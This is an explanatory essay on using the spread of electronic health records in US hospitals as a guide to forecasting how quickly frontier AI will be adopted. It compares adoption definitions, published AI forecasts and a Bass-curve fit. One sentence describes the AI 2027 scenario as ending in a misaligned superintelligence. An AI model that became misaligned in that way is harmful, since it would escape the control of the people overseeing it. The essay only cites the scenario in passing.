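# Using the history of hospital IT to forecast how quickly frontier AI spreads

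## Electronic health records and the parts of an adoption forecast

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital or medical practice uses to keep patient records, order care and bill for it. Engineers built the first EHR systems for hospitals in the 1960s. Fewer than one in ten US hospitals used even a basic EHR in 2008, but more than eight in ten did by 2015, after Congress had started paying for the change. Some health economists now use that history as a guide to how quickly hospitals will adopt artificial intelligence. Forecasters can also use it as a guide to the spread of frontier AI in general, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which are too new to have a long adoption record.

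### One patient's stay

*The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers* (Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen, 2021) describes an electronic health record as, at its core, "a digitized medical chart". Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with pneumonia. A nurse opens her record and sees her age, her past diagnoses and the drugs she takes, along with notes and test results from any earlier visits to the same hospital.

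With order entry, a physician orders a chest X-ray, blood tests and an antibiotic by picking them on a screen, and the system sends each order straight to the department that will carry it out. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety agency, divides the handling of a paper drug order into ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. One classic study found that about 90% of medication errors in hospitals happened while someone was writing or reading the order. Order entry removes the handwriting, but it does much less to stop a nurse from giving the right drug to the wrong patient.

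While the physician fills in the antibiotic order, the software's decision support feature proposes a dose and checks the drug against the woman's allergies and other medicines. Better versions also use her blood results to warn the physician if her kidneys are weak and the drug could harm them. Physicians who see too many warnings start to ignore them, even the critical ones, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue.

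Over the next few days, physicians write notes on her progress and nurses enter their assessments. ASTP's *Adoption of Electronic Health Record Systems among U.S. Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals* (2016), a brief from the federal health-IT office, explains that the expert panel that drew up the standard US definition of a basic EHR could not agree on whether to require notes, so it ended up with two definitions. The stricter one requires ten functions, including notes, in at least one unit of the hospital. A hospital could therefore count as an adopter while this patient's own ward still worked on paper.

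When she goes home, billing staff turn the record into codes, with pneumonia as the principal diagnosis and up to 24 secondary ones. One line in a physician's note can add a complication that raises the payment. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, pays $4,175 for a pneumonia stay with no complication on file, $5,691 with a minor one, such as an asthma attack, and $8,505 with a major one, such as acute respiratory failure, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (2021).

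### Who pays, who chooses and who uses

Medicare pays hospitals mainly through that fixed sum per stay. It assigns each discharge to one of 772 diagnosis groups and multiplies the group's weight, which reflects the average cost of such patients, by a base rate. The base rate for fiscal 2026 is $6,753 for operating costs plus $524 for capital, according to the current revision of *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. A hospital in an area with average wages therefore receives about $7,277 times the weight, before various adjustments. The length of the stay has little effect on the payment, so if the hospital gets the woman well in three days instead of five, it usually keeps the savings.

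Medicare pays her physicians separately, under a fee schedule for their own services during the stay, according to *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. These arrangements are called fee for service, meaning that the insurer pays for each unit of care. When Medicare pays a hospital for an inpatient, the unit is the whole stay. Private insurers negotiate their own terms. Medicare accounted for 25% of US spending on hospital care in 2023, private insurers for 37%, and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, for 19%, according to KFF's *Key Facts About Hospitals*.

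Hospitals have uneven financial incentives to adopt software. A system that saves nurses an hour during a Medicare stay saves the hospital money, but one that keeps the patient out of the hospital costs it a payment. A system that helps physicians document complications more fully brings in revenue without changing the patient's care. In *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"* (2024), the Stanford physician and economist David Chan argues that under fee for service, and with few competitors in many local markets, health systems have not typically raised profits by cutting costs. He concludes that even very effective technology may therefore fail to reduce costs.

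Senior managers choose the EHR, but physicians and nurses, who know far more about care, work in it all day. Bronsoler and colleagues cite a study in which nurses who did not find the software helpful quickly found ways around it. The choice of supplier is also narrow, since three vendors (Epic, Meditech and Cerner) held over 65% of the US market in 2015.

### Fifty years, or six

Lockheed, the aerospace company, began work on a hospital information system in 1964. Around the same time, the University of Utah and 3M started on an early decision-support system. Massachusetts General Hospital followed in 1968 with an outpatient record, and the Department of Veterans Affairs brought EHRs into its hospitals in the 1970s (Atherton 2011, *Development of the Electronic Health Record*).

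Most other hospitals stayed largely on paper for another thirty years. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government on health, argued for EHRs and said the obstacles were missing standards, security concerns, and cost. *Impact of Electronic Health Record Use on Cognitive Load and Burnout*, a later review, adds that many physicians disliked the systems and that nobody had much financial reason to buy one.

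Under HITECH, a 2009 law, the federal government paid hospitals and doctors to adopt EHRs and later penalised those that did not. According to ASTP, the share of hospitals with at least a basic EHR that included clinical notes rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 15.6% in 2010, 44.4% in 2012 and 83.8% in 2015. By 2015, 96% had a certified system, but this is a looser test because a hospital can have software that it barely uses.

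The lag is about fifty years measured from Lockheed and about six measured from HITECH. A forecaster who applies "the EHR lag" to AI needs to specify which lag they mean and why it fits AI.

### From capability to gain

A forecast of AI's effects has to cover all five steps between an impressive demonstration and a better-run hospital. The best example of these steps is El Camino Hospital in Mountain View, California, the first community hospital to install Lockheed's system. The dates come from *Computers, Systems Theory, and the Making of a Wired Hospital* (Plotnick, 2010).

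| Link | What has to happen | El Camino Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The technology can do the task | Lockheed starts in 1964; from 1966 its engineers spend about two years watching work at the Mayo Clinic |
| Product | A vendor offers something a hospital can run | Technicon, a laboratory-equipment firm, buys the prototype in May 1971 and contracts with El Camino |
| Adoption | Staff put it into regular use | About 66% of users oppose it in mid-1972; in 1974 about 94% of nurses and a majority of the 300 physicians vote to keep it |
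| Changed work | People do their jobs differently | Physicians become responsible for clear, complete orders, a burden that nurses had carried |
| Measurable gain | Cost, output or quality improves by an amount someone can measure | By 1975 outside evaluators find lower operating costs and shorter stays |

That is eleven years from the start of development to a measured gain, at one hospital, under unusually favorable conditions. Until 1974 Technicon charged only what the hospital saved, and the federal government paid for a four-year evaluation. The links also overlapped: engineers made between 2,000 and 3,000 changes to the system in its first year of use, so the product was still taking shape while the staff were deciding whether to accept it. The system spread slowly after its success at El Camino. By 1987 it ran at 85 sites, in a country with several thousand hospitals.

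A few terms keep the links apart. Deployment is what a vendor does when it makes a product available. Adoption is what an organisation or person does when it puts the product into regular use, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a whole population, along with the changes in work that go with it. For a single hospital the arithmetic is simple:

date of gain = date of usable product + time to adoption + time from adoption to gain

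The timing is less simple for a whole population of hospitals, because they adopt at different times. Suppose half of them adopt within six years and each needs four years after adopting to show a gain. In year six, half the hospitals have the system, but only those that adopted in the first two years show a gain. A forecast that considered only adoption would date the benefits years too early.

Anyone who puts numbers into this chain makes three assumptions, stated or not. The first is the adoption lag, the time from a usable product to its regular use by a stated share of the population. The second is the amount of complementary investment, the spending on training, staff, redesigned work and data that the technology needs before it brings benefits. At El Camino this included a standing team of industrial engineers, vendor engineers, a nurse and a part-time physician. The third is organisational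 bottlenecks, the steps whose pace depends on people, committees or outside bodies however good the software is. Melville Hodge, who ran Technicon's hospital business, came to believe that "hospital managers, not computer systems, save money". El Camino's evaluators thought the system workable for physicians if they were willing to change their methods.

### Has EHR research already answered the question?

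In September 2022, a group of economists met for two days to discuss AI in health care. Idris Adjerid, who studies business information technology at Virginia Tech, came away thinking about one comment by Chan, who had asked whether research on the spread of EHRs had already largely answered many of the group's questions about AI.

Adjerid's (2024) two-page *Comment on Chapters 1 and 2* agrees with much of this. Adjerid writes that what economists learned from EHRs will "almost certainly" apply to AI, and highlights three requirements: clinicians have to use the tool well, incentives have to align, and hospitals have to rework their processes around its output. All three fall in the later links of the chain, where El Camino had trouble. But Adjerid thinks the most valuable new research will look at how AI differs from EHRs, and gives three examples.

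AI might substitute for skilled people. EHRs never replaced physicians, so their adoption depended on persuading the physicians a hospital already employed. If AI can do part of physicians' work, a new company with a small staff could enter the market without persuading an existing hospital to adopt it, and the adoption lag of existing hospitals would matter less. Adjerid recognizes that large incumbents could instead use the data they hold to strengthen their position.

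AI's outputs are also probabilistic, whereas EHRs mostly gave fixed answers, such as that two drugs interact. A model that suggests a likely diagnosis is offering a judgement in a domain that physicians regard as their own, and they may reject it. Adjerid wonders whether it would sometimes be best to show clinicians less of the AI's output. This difference probably adds steps to the chain, since someone has to decide when to trust the output and who is responsible when it is wrong.

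The remaining difference is that AI may change what patients want. Hardly anybody chose a hospital for its order-entry screens, but patients might choose a cheaper AI service over a clinic visit. Adjerid leaves open when they would do so and when they would prefer a person, and points to mental health, where AI-powered platforms had already done well even though privacy and human contact matter a lot. If patients adopt AI directly, hospital managers no longer control adoption, and a lag estimated from hospital purchases is based on the wrong population.

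The list is short and dated, and it omits AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step work. The more recent *Déjà Vu?* (Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds a different legal and regulatory setting, a workforce with less capacity to absorb new work, and a faster pace of change. Only the last clearly suggests quicker adoption, and the strained workforce suggests slower adoption. The physician and author Bob Wachter, interviewed for Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), sees some signs that health care has learned from its clumsy EHR rollout. If he is right, that rollout is a less reliable guide to how AI will spread.

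### One case is a thin reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters use to make a starting estimate. To predict when a new hospital wing will open, a forecaster can look up how late the last twenty wings were, start from the middle of that range, and then adjust for what is special about the new one. This helps keep the forecaster from relying too heavily on the details of the new plan, which tend to sound persuasive.

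Several past technologies give a forecaster more information than EHRs alone, though it is tempting to rely on that one case. If the lag for AI comes from the same distribution as the lags of earlier technologies, a single past case, however detailed, implies a 50% chance that AI will be faster and doesn't show by how much. With nine past cases, the chance that AI's lag falls between the shortest and the longest is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 80%.

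The thousands of hospitals that adopted electronic health records add little evidence about how long such a technology takes to spread. They bought similar software from a handful of vendors under the same federal law, so on that question they come close to being a single observation. They are far more useful for estimating how widely organisations vary when they all adopt the same technology.

EHRs come to mind because they were slow, expensive and heavily studied, which also creates a selection problem. Bronsoler and colleagues counted three publications with the term in their title or abstract in 1990 and 3,989 in 2018. Faster cases from the same industry, such as telehealth, get less attention. The same review cites a federal count of telehealth visits that was 154% higher in March 2020 than a year earlier, because the pandemic had given clinics and patients an urgent reason to change.

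Britain's attempt to adopt EHRs went worse than America's. In the mid-2000s, the National Health Service spent $16 billion on a national programme that failed. Because the NHS had a single integrated insurer and no fee for service, Bronsoler and colleagues suspect that slow adoption has more fundamental causes than the peculiarities of American payment. The two cases are not independent, though, because the head of the British programme helped to interest President George W. Bush in a similar American effort.

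A better reference class would include industries outside medicine. Bronsoler and colleagues were struck by how much the findings on health IT resemble those on business computing generally, where results depend heavily on management and skills. This resemblance is a reason to pool hospitals with other industries. It is harder to say whether AI that does part of the work itself belongs in that pool, since nearly all the technologies in it needed people to operate them.

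## What AI forecasts assume about the speed of adoption

Almost every forecast of AI's economic effects depends on an adoption lag, but forecasters seldom publish one. In a few cases the lag is a parameter in a model. More often it is implicit in a condition attached to the headline date, or in the gap between the capabilities forecasters expect AI to have and the effects they expect on jobs and output. Testing these assumptions against the hospital record requires identifying them first.

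### Capability, revenue, use and economic effect

People often compare AI forecasts that are about different quantities. A capability forecast predicts when AI will be able to do some kind of work. For example, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to predict the arrival of an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so good at programming that an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

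The group's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), notes that the annualised revenue of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has grown about tenfold a year for several years. It expects growth to slow and uses a rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. Revenue is closer to adoption than a test score is, because somebody has decided to buy. But customers can pay for an AI subscription and leave it half used, just as a hospital could own a certified EHR and barely use it.

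Forecasts of use are rarer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations every month. The median expert expects AI to assist 18% of US work hours by 2030. A prediction-market page on the same question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, gives the panel's figures for earlier years as 4% in 2025 and 8% in 2027.

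The last quantity is economic effect, usually growth in gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the median economist expects US growth of 2.5% a year in 2030, compared with about 2.0% in the usual official and private forecasts.

Someone can be right about when very capable AI will arrive and wrong about how quickly it will spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore treats the speed of diffusion as a separate dimension of disagreement. Some of the people it groups as economic skeptics expect very capable AI soon but don't expect economic transformation until the 2040s or later.

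### Recovering the assumption from the numbers

Readers can sometimes work out the assumption by division. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk about the April 2025 essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan cited an estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI. But they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the gain by the share of hours gives 25% at both ends of the range, so the productivity estimate amounts to a 25% gain in each assisted hour.

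Applying the same 25% gain to each assisted hour turns forecasts of use into forecasts of productivity. The expert panel's forecast rise from 4% to 18% of hours would add 3.5% to labour productivity over five years, or about 0.7 points a year. Karger and colleagues' economists expect a slower rise, from 3.35% in 2024 to 10.1% in 2030, which would add 1.7% over six years, or just under 0.3 points a year. The results differ only because the forecasts assume different speeds of adoption. Both calculations also assume no benefit lag, so that every assisted hour brings its full gain from the first day, which did not happen for El Camino's staff.

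Other forecasters assume an adoption curve of their own. In Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), AI's contribution to annual productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and growth returns to its old trend once adoption saturates. The assumed curve is therefore steepest around 2032. The paper projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

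Karger and colleagues' survey provides a third way to examine these assumptions, because it asked about AI's capabilities and their consequences separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with a proven record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public. Each respondent considered three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and a capability counts only if AI delivers it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay its use.

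In the rapid scenario, where AI matches humans on cost and beats them on quality, the median economist expects generative AI to assist 24.2% of work hours in 2030 and GDP to grow by 3.3% a year. The 24.2% somewhat understates the spread of AI, because work that a company hands over to AI entirely no longer counts as human work hours. Even so, the economists are assuming slow adoption. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, reports that some explained this in written comments by pointing to lags of several decades between the spread of electrification, cars and personal computers and the productivity gains from them.

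Karger and colleagues also measured how much these views matter by splitting the spread in economists' forecasts of 2030 growth into its sources. More than four fifths was each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth among economists who were picturing the same level of AI made up 16.1%, and disagreement about which level would arrive made up only 0.3%. That contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who concluded in 2025 that people disagree about the AI and hardly at all about the economics. However, each scenario bundled robots with office work, so two economists could choose the same scenario while imagining quite different machines. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled the answers towards the past.

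### Decades, or half a point a year

Narayanan and Kapoor argue at the greatest length that adoption determines how quickly AI has an impact. They divide the path from invention to impact into four stages, each with its own measure of progress and its own limit on speed. In the first, researchers develop methods and capabilities, and benchmarks track their progress. This stage slows when researchers crowd onto the same ideas. In the second, companies build products, which should be tested by studying how much they help people. A model that passes the bar exam can still be too unreliable for a lawyer to use, because a lawyer's job is different from answering exam questions.

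The third stage is early adoption, when people have to learn what the tool is good for and take care where mistakes are dangerous. Surveys can track this stage. In the last stage, organisations, laws and norms adapt, which shows up in economic statistics. Narayanan's example is the electrification of factories, where owners had to change how the factory worked before they benefited from the new power source. These last two stages correspond to the adoption and changed-work links at El Camino.

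Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. In the later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor add that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. They think earlier software already captured much of the easy productivity gain in office work, and that regulation and institutions hold back the rest. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

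Their evidence on current use is more mixed than they allow. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them each day. But use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A product change had removed a barrier that looked like slow human learning. Software makers also reworked their products to suit hospital staff, though El Camino needed thousands of changes.

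The thesis is also hard to score as a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say 2027 will look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think human choices leave the outcome open.

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which he calls "very much a guess". Over thirty years that would leave GDP about 16% higher than otherwise. Three of his reasons concern adoption. Less productive sectors, many of them governmental or subsidised, tend to take up a growing share of the economy, and they adopt slowly. If AI produced good drug ideas ten times faster, patients would still have to wait for the regulator to approve the drugs. And in some kinds of teamwork the weakest member determines the team's output, so a much smarter AI adds little once the humans are the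 weakest members.

Cowen cites electricity, which arguably took up to forty years to spread, and expects AI to spread faster, but he doesn't say by how much. He also relies on US growth having rarely strayed far from 2% a year. That average already reflects the adoption lags of past technologies, so we can't derive a separate lag for AI from his half-point estimate of its effect on annual growth and compare it with the lag for hospitals.

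### Forecasts with no adoption lag

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario in which AI advances from clumsy agents to a misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027. Progress accelerates because a leading company uses its models to write code and do AI research, which produces better models, which speed up the research again. This feedback loop does not require the rest of the economy to have adopted much AI.

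Adoption plays little part in the group's mid-2026 calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies about twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. On these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

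The uncertain input is how much AI speeds up work now. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average speed-up of four times. A study by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to about spring 2029. The calculation does not account for customers, regulators or procurement committees.

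In the same revision, the forecasters stated that all their dates now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents implied that they had adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had assumed none. They also graded the original scenario and judged that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of its pace.

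Leaving adoption out is easier to defend in a forecast about a few laboratories than in one about the whole economy. *GATE* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, simulates the world economy, with one imaginary planner dividing output between consumption, chips, AI research and ordinary capital. The share of work that AI can do depends only on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The share starts to rise at one threshold and reaches 100% at another, in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the thresholds are 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ calculations, a model trained with 10³³ can do half of the tasks that AI could not do before. The planner can use AI for those tasks at once, as long as it has enough chips and the benefit exceeds the cost.

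GATE does have frictions, but they concern building things. The cost of adding an amount *I* a year to a stock of physical capital *K* is

cost = *I* + *a* × *I*² / (2*K*)

where *a* is a number of years that sets how painful it is to expand quickly. If *a* is two years and the stock is 100, adding 10 costs 11, but adding 50 costs 75. For chips the penalty rises even more steeply, because a new chip factory takes between 1.6 and 2.2 years to start production. The model has no term for training staff, redesigning their work or getting permission. Epoch's researchers list regulation among the bottlenecks they may add later.

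GATE comes closest to modelling changes in work in its treatment of displaced workers, for whom it offers two extremes. Tasks in the model complement each other, so the ones that AI cannot do limit the value of the rest. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a middling value for this kind of model, and unlimited AI labour for half of all tasks, the economy's effective labour input rises fourfold if every displaced worker moves to the remaining half, but only doubles if nobody moves. GATE assumes frictionless movement by default, which Epoch's researchers acknowledge gives a relatively aggressive estimate. But the model also leaves out AI's effect on research outside the AI industry, which would raise growth.

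### Between the extremes

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects adoption to be fast but not instant. His best-known economic forecast, which Karger and colleagues cite, is that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. For that to happen, employers would have to adopt AI and then reorganise around it in less time than US hospitals took to install EHRs after HITECH.

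The assumption about adoption speed is easiest to find in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute. The paper sets one path for the share of tasks that AI affects and another for how widely people use it on those tasks, such as the share of contract reviews that go through AI. Other inputs cover the gain per task and how much AI replaces workers instead of helping them. The three scenarios put US GDP in 2030 at 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% above where it would be without AI. In the 32% scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, which gives US offices about four years to make the change.

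Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They asked 10,980 US adults separate questions about capability and use, and the median answers were near the middle scenario. Because capability and use are separated, a forecaster can replace the paper's estimate of diffusion with one from EHRs without changing the other inputs.

| Forecast | Quantity | Adoption lag | Complementary investment | Bottleneck |
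|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economic and social impact | Decades, with no year given | Learning, reorganised firms, new laws | Institutions |
| Cowen | GDP growth | Unstated, but shorter than electricity's forty years | Fitting AI in with human work | Regulators, slow sectors, the weakest human in a team |
| *AI 2027* | Speed of AI research | None outside the laboratory | Computing power | Human programmers and researchers |
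| *GATE* | Automation and output | None | Chips, factories, AI research | Tasks AI cannot yet do, chip supply |
| Amodei | Unemployment | Under five years, by implication | None specified | None specified |
| Karger and colleagues' economists | Use and GDP growth | AI assists 10.1% of work hours by 2030 | Retooling, data centres | Human labour, energy, institutions |
| Korinek and colleagues | GDP to 2030 | A separate input for each scenario | New capital, which arrives slowly | Workers changing occupation |

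### Inside the laboratory and outside it

An AI company that uses its own models for research completes all five links, from capability to measurable gain, internally. The people who build the tool also use it, their work is already digital, and failed tests reveal coding mistakes within minutes. The company that pays for the tool also keeps the benefit. Only a handful of such companies matter to the forecast, so diffusion adds little delay.

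Suppose AI becomes able to do some large class of office work in 2028, and the laboratories get their speed-up that year. If the only delay elsewhere is the six years that hospitals, schools and insurers need to adopt it, the economy gets most of its gain from them around 2034. If they need twelve years, it does so around 2040. Doubling the lag therefore moves the economy-wide forecast back six years but doesn't change the laboratory forecast. Slow sectors also count for more in GDP as the fast ones get cheaper, as Cowen argues.

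The separation is incomplete because even a laboratory has complementary work to do. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added to its model the time a company needs to train a new AI system before it can use a better algorithm, and its forecast of the later acceleration became somewhat slower. The separation is also incomplete because customers' payments help to buy the next round of chips, which GATE models by putting part of each year's output back into AI. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects a faster acceleration than the group's model gives, mainly because AI could also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A forecast that relies on factories adopting AI must again include an adoption lag.

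The 2026 revisions fit this division. Karger and colleagues compared their respondents with members of the expert panel who answered in February 2026. The panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. People had become more optimistic about the technology without changing their minds about how quickly others would adopt it.

The main dispute is whether better AI can shorten that lag. Narayanan and Kapoor think it cannot, because the obstacles lie outside the technology. Some opponents argue that sufficiently human-like AI would be as easy to take on as a new employee. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems start improving themselves, which they thought the field was nowhere close to achieving. They also recall that Kokotajlo wrote an essay in 2021 forecasting both AI technology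 and its effects on society in 2026. His predictions about the technology proved remarkably accurate, but those about its effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has since acknowledged.

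## Choosing a measure of adoption and fitting a curve

To tell whether AI is spreading faster than EHRs did, a forecaster first has to decide what counts as adoption. In 2008, 1.5%, 9% or about half of US hospitals had an EHR, depending on the definition. A forecaster who applies a strict definition to EHRs and a loose one to AI will conclude that AI is spreading much faster, even if it isn't.

### What counted as an EHR in 2008

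The strictest figures come from a 2008 survey by Ashish Jha, then at Harvard, and his colleagues. They wrote to every acute-care hospital in the American Hospital Association, and 2,952 replied, about 63%. They defined a comprehensive EHR as one with 24 functions, such as physicians' notes and laboratory reports, in all of a hospital's major clinical units, and a basic EHR as one with at least ten functions in at least one unit (Harvard School of Public Health press release, *Study finds U.S. hospitals extremely slow to adopt electronic health records*, 2009). *Use of electronic health records in U.S. hospitals* (2009) found that 1.5% of hospitals had a comprehensive EHR and another 7.6% had only a basic one.

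These add up to 9.1%, which is where "fewer than one in ten" comes from. ASTP's figure for 2008 is 9.4% because it also counts children's and cancer hospitals and weights the replies slightly differently.

"Fewer than 2%" can refer to either of two findings. One is the 1.5% of hospitals with a comprehensive EHR. The other comes from the following year's survey by Jha's team. Harvard Gazette's *U.S. hospitals making only modest gains in adoption of electronic health records* reports that only 2% of hospitals would have met "meaningful use", the federal standard for receiving HITECH payments. That standard covered how a hospital used its software as well as what software it owned.

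Looser definitions give much higher figures. In Jha's survey, 17% of hospitals had computerised order entry for drugs. Dranove, Garthwaite and Li counted a hospital as an adopter if it had either order entry or electronic physicians' notes in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*. By that definition, 48% of independent hospitals and 55% of those in multi-hospital systems had adopted by 2008, according to a passage quoted by The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog. Hospitals had computerised their laboratories and X-ray departments earlier still. Fierce Healthcare's *Very few hospitals boast comprehensive EHR systems* reports that 75% had electronic systems for both, so on that measure most of the diffusion happened before HITECH began.

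Some definitions also allow a comparison over time. HIMSS, a health-IT association, grades hospitals from Stage 0 to Stage 7, and at Stage 4 clinicians enter their own orders electronically. The HIMSS figures below come from *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* (Kharrazi, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018), and the rest from ASTP.

| What counts as adoption | 2008 | 2014 |
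|---|---|---|
| 24 functions in every clinical unit | 1.6% | 34.4% |
| HIMSS Stage 4 or higher | about 6% | about 68% |
| Ten functions, including notes, in at least one unit | 9.4% | 75.5% |
| The same, without notes | 13.4% | 83.2% |
| Possession of a certified system | no figure | 97% |

The claim that EHRs had reached nearly every hospital by 2014 comes from the last row. Bronsoler and colleagues compare that 97% with the "fewer than 10%" from before HITECH, which suggests a rise of almost 90 points in about six years. With the same definition throughout, the rise was 66 points.

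Other researchers join the two measures into a single series. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* reports that EHR use among hospitals has risen 87 percentage points since 2008, but its series counts something close to a basic EHR until 2013 and a certified one from 2014. In ASTP's figures, switching from the basic measure in 2013 (59.4%) to the certified measure in 2014 (96.9%) produces a jump of 37.5 points. The basic measure alone rose 16.1 points that year, so the change of definition accounts for the other 21.4.

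ASTP's preferred definition changed with federal policy too. The first stage of the payment programme did not require clinicians' notes, and ASTP's early reports left them out. Once the second stage required notes, ASTP added them to its headline figure.

### Having a system and using it

ASTP counts a hospital as possessing a certified EHR once it has a legal agreement with the vendor, and notes that this is not equivalent to adoption. The basic measure comes closer to adoption but records only whether a function is present. One person, usually the chief information officer, answered the survey for the whole hospital, and a hospital that left a question blank scored zero for it. Jha said the 2008 survey had not looked at how hospitals used their systems.

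The same gap appears in figures for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion", and that the useful facts are how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Their best example is the "thinking" models, which fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried each day even after almost a year. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI, including those who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

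Measures of AI adoption have rough counterparts in hospital IT. A company's AI subscription is like a hospital's contract for certified software. A "yes" to a survey question about whether anyone in the company uses AI is like a basic EHR in one unit. The share of work hours that AI assists is closer to a comprehensive EHR, since it depends on how far the tool has spread within the organisation. Only 1.5% of hospitals had a comprehensive EHR in 2008, after four decades of commercial and academic effort, so a low share of work hours a few years into generative AI doesn't show that AI is spreading more slowly than EHRs did.

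The right measure of adoption depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. A forecast of fewer prescribing errors needs the share of drug orders that physicians enter electronically. A forecast of national productivity needs hours of use or, better, tasks completed. Subscriptions suit a forecast of vendors' revenue.

### The Bass model

With a measure chosen, the usual next step is to fit an S-shaped curve to its early values and extend it. Frank Bass published the most common formula in 1969 to predict sales of consumer durables:

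d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

*F* is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time *t*, so 1 − *F* is the share who haven't yet. The first bracket is the rate at which those remaining adopt. It is the sum of *p*, a constant that represents influence from outside the group, such as advertising or government pressure, and *qF*, which represents imitation and grows as more of the group adopts. Adoption starts quickly and then tapers off when *p* is high, and starts slowly and then accelerates when *q* is high.

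The formula also needs a ceiling, *M*, the share of the whole population that will ever adopt. If the ceiling is 80% and *F* has reached one half, then 40% of the population has adopted. The standard version keeps the ceiling fixed.

Solving the equation from a start of zero gives

*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*) e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

In *Adoption of Electronic Health Records (EHRs) in China*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2021) fitted the model to US hospital surveys from 2008 to 2017. They report *q* as 0.58, *p* as 0.02 and the ratio *q*/*p* as 24.33, so the unrounded *p* is about 0.024.

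For 2012, if the curve starts from zero in 2007 and has a ceiling of 100%, *t* is 5 and (*p* + *q*)*t* is 0.604 × 5 = 3.02. The exponential term e^(−3.02) is 0.0488, so the top of the fraction is 1 − 0.0488 = 0.951 and the bottom is 1 + 24.33 × 0.0488 = 2.187. Dividing gives 0.435, or 43.5% of hospitals. ASTP's survey found 44.4%. The results for the other years are as follows.

| Year | Survey (basic EHR with notes) | Bass curve |
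|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.4% | 3.2% |
| 2009 | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| 2010 | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| 2011 | 27.6% | 28.7% |
| 2012 | 44.4% | 43.5% |
| 2013 | 59.4% | 59.0% |
| 2014 | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| 2015 | 83.8% | 83.1% |

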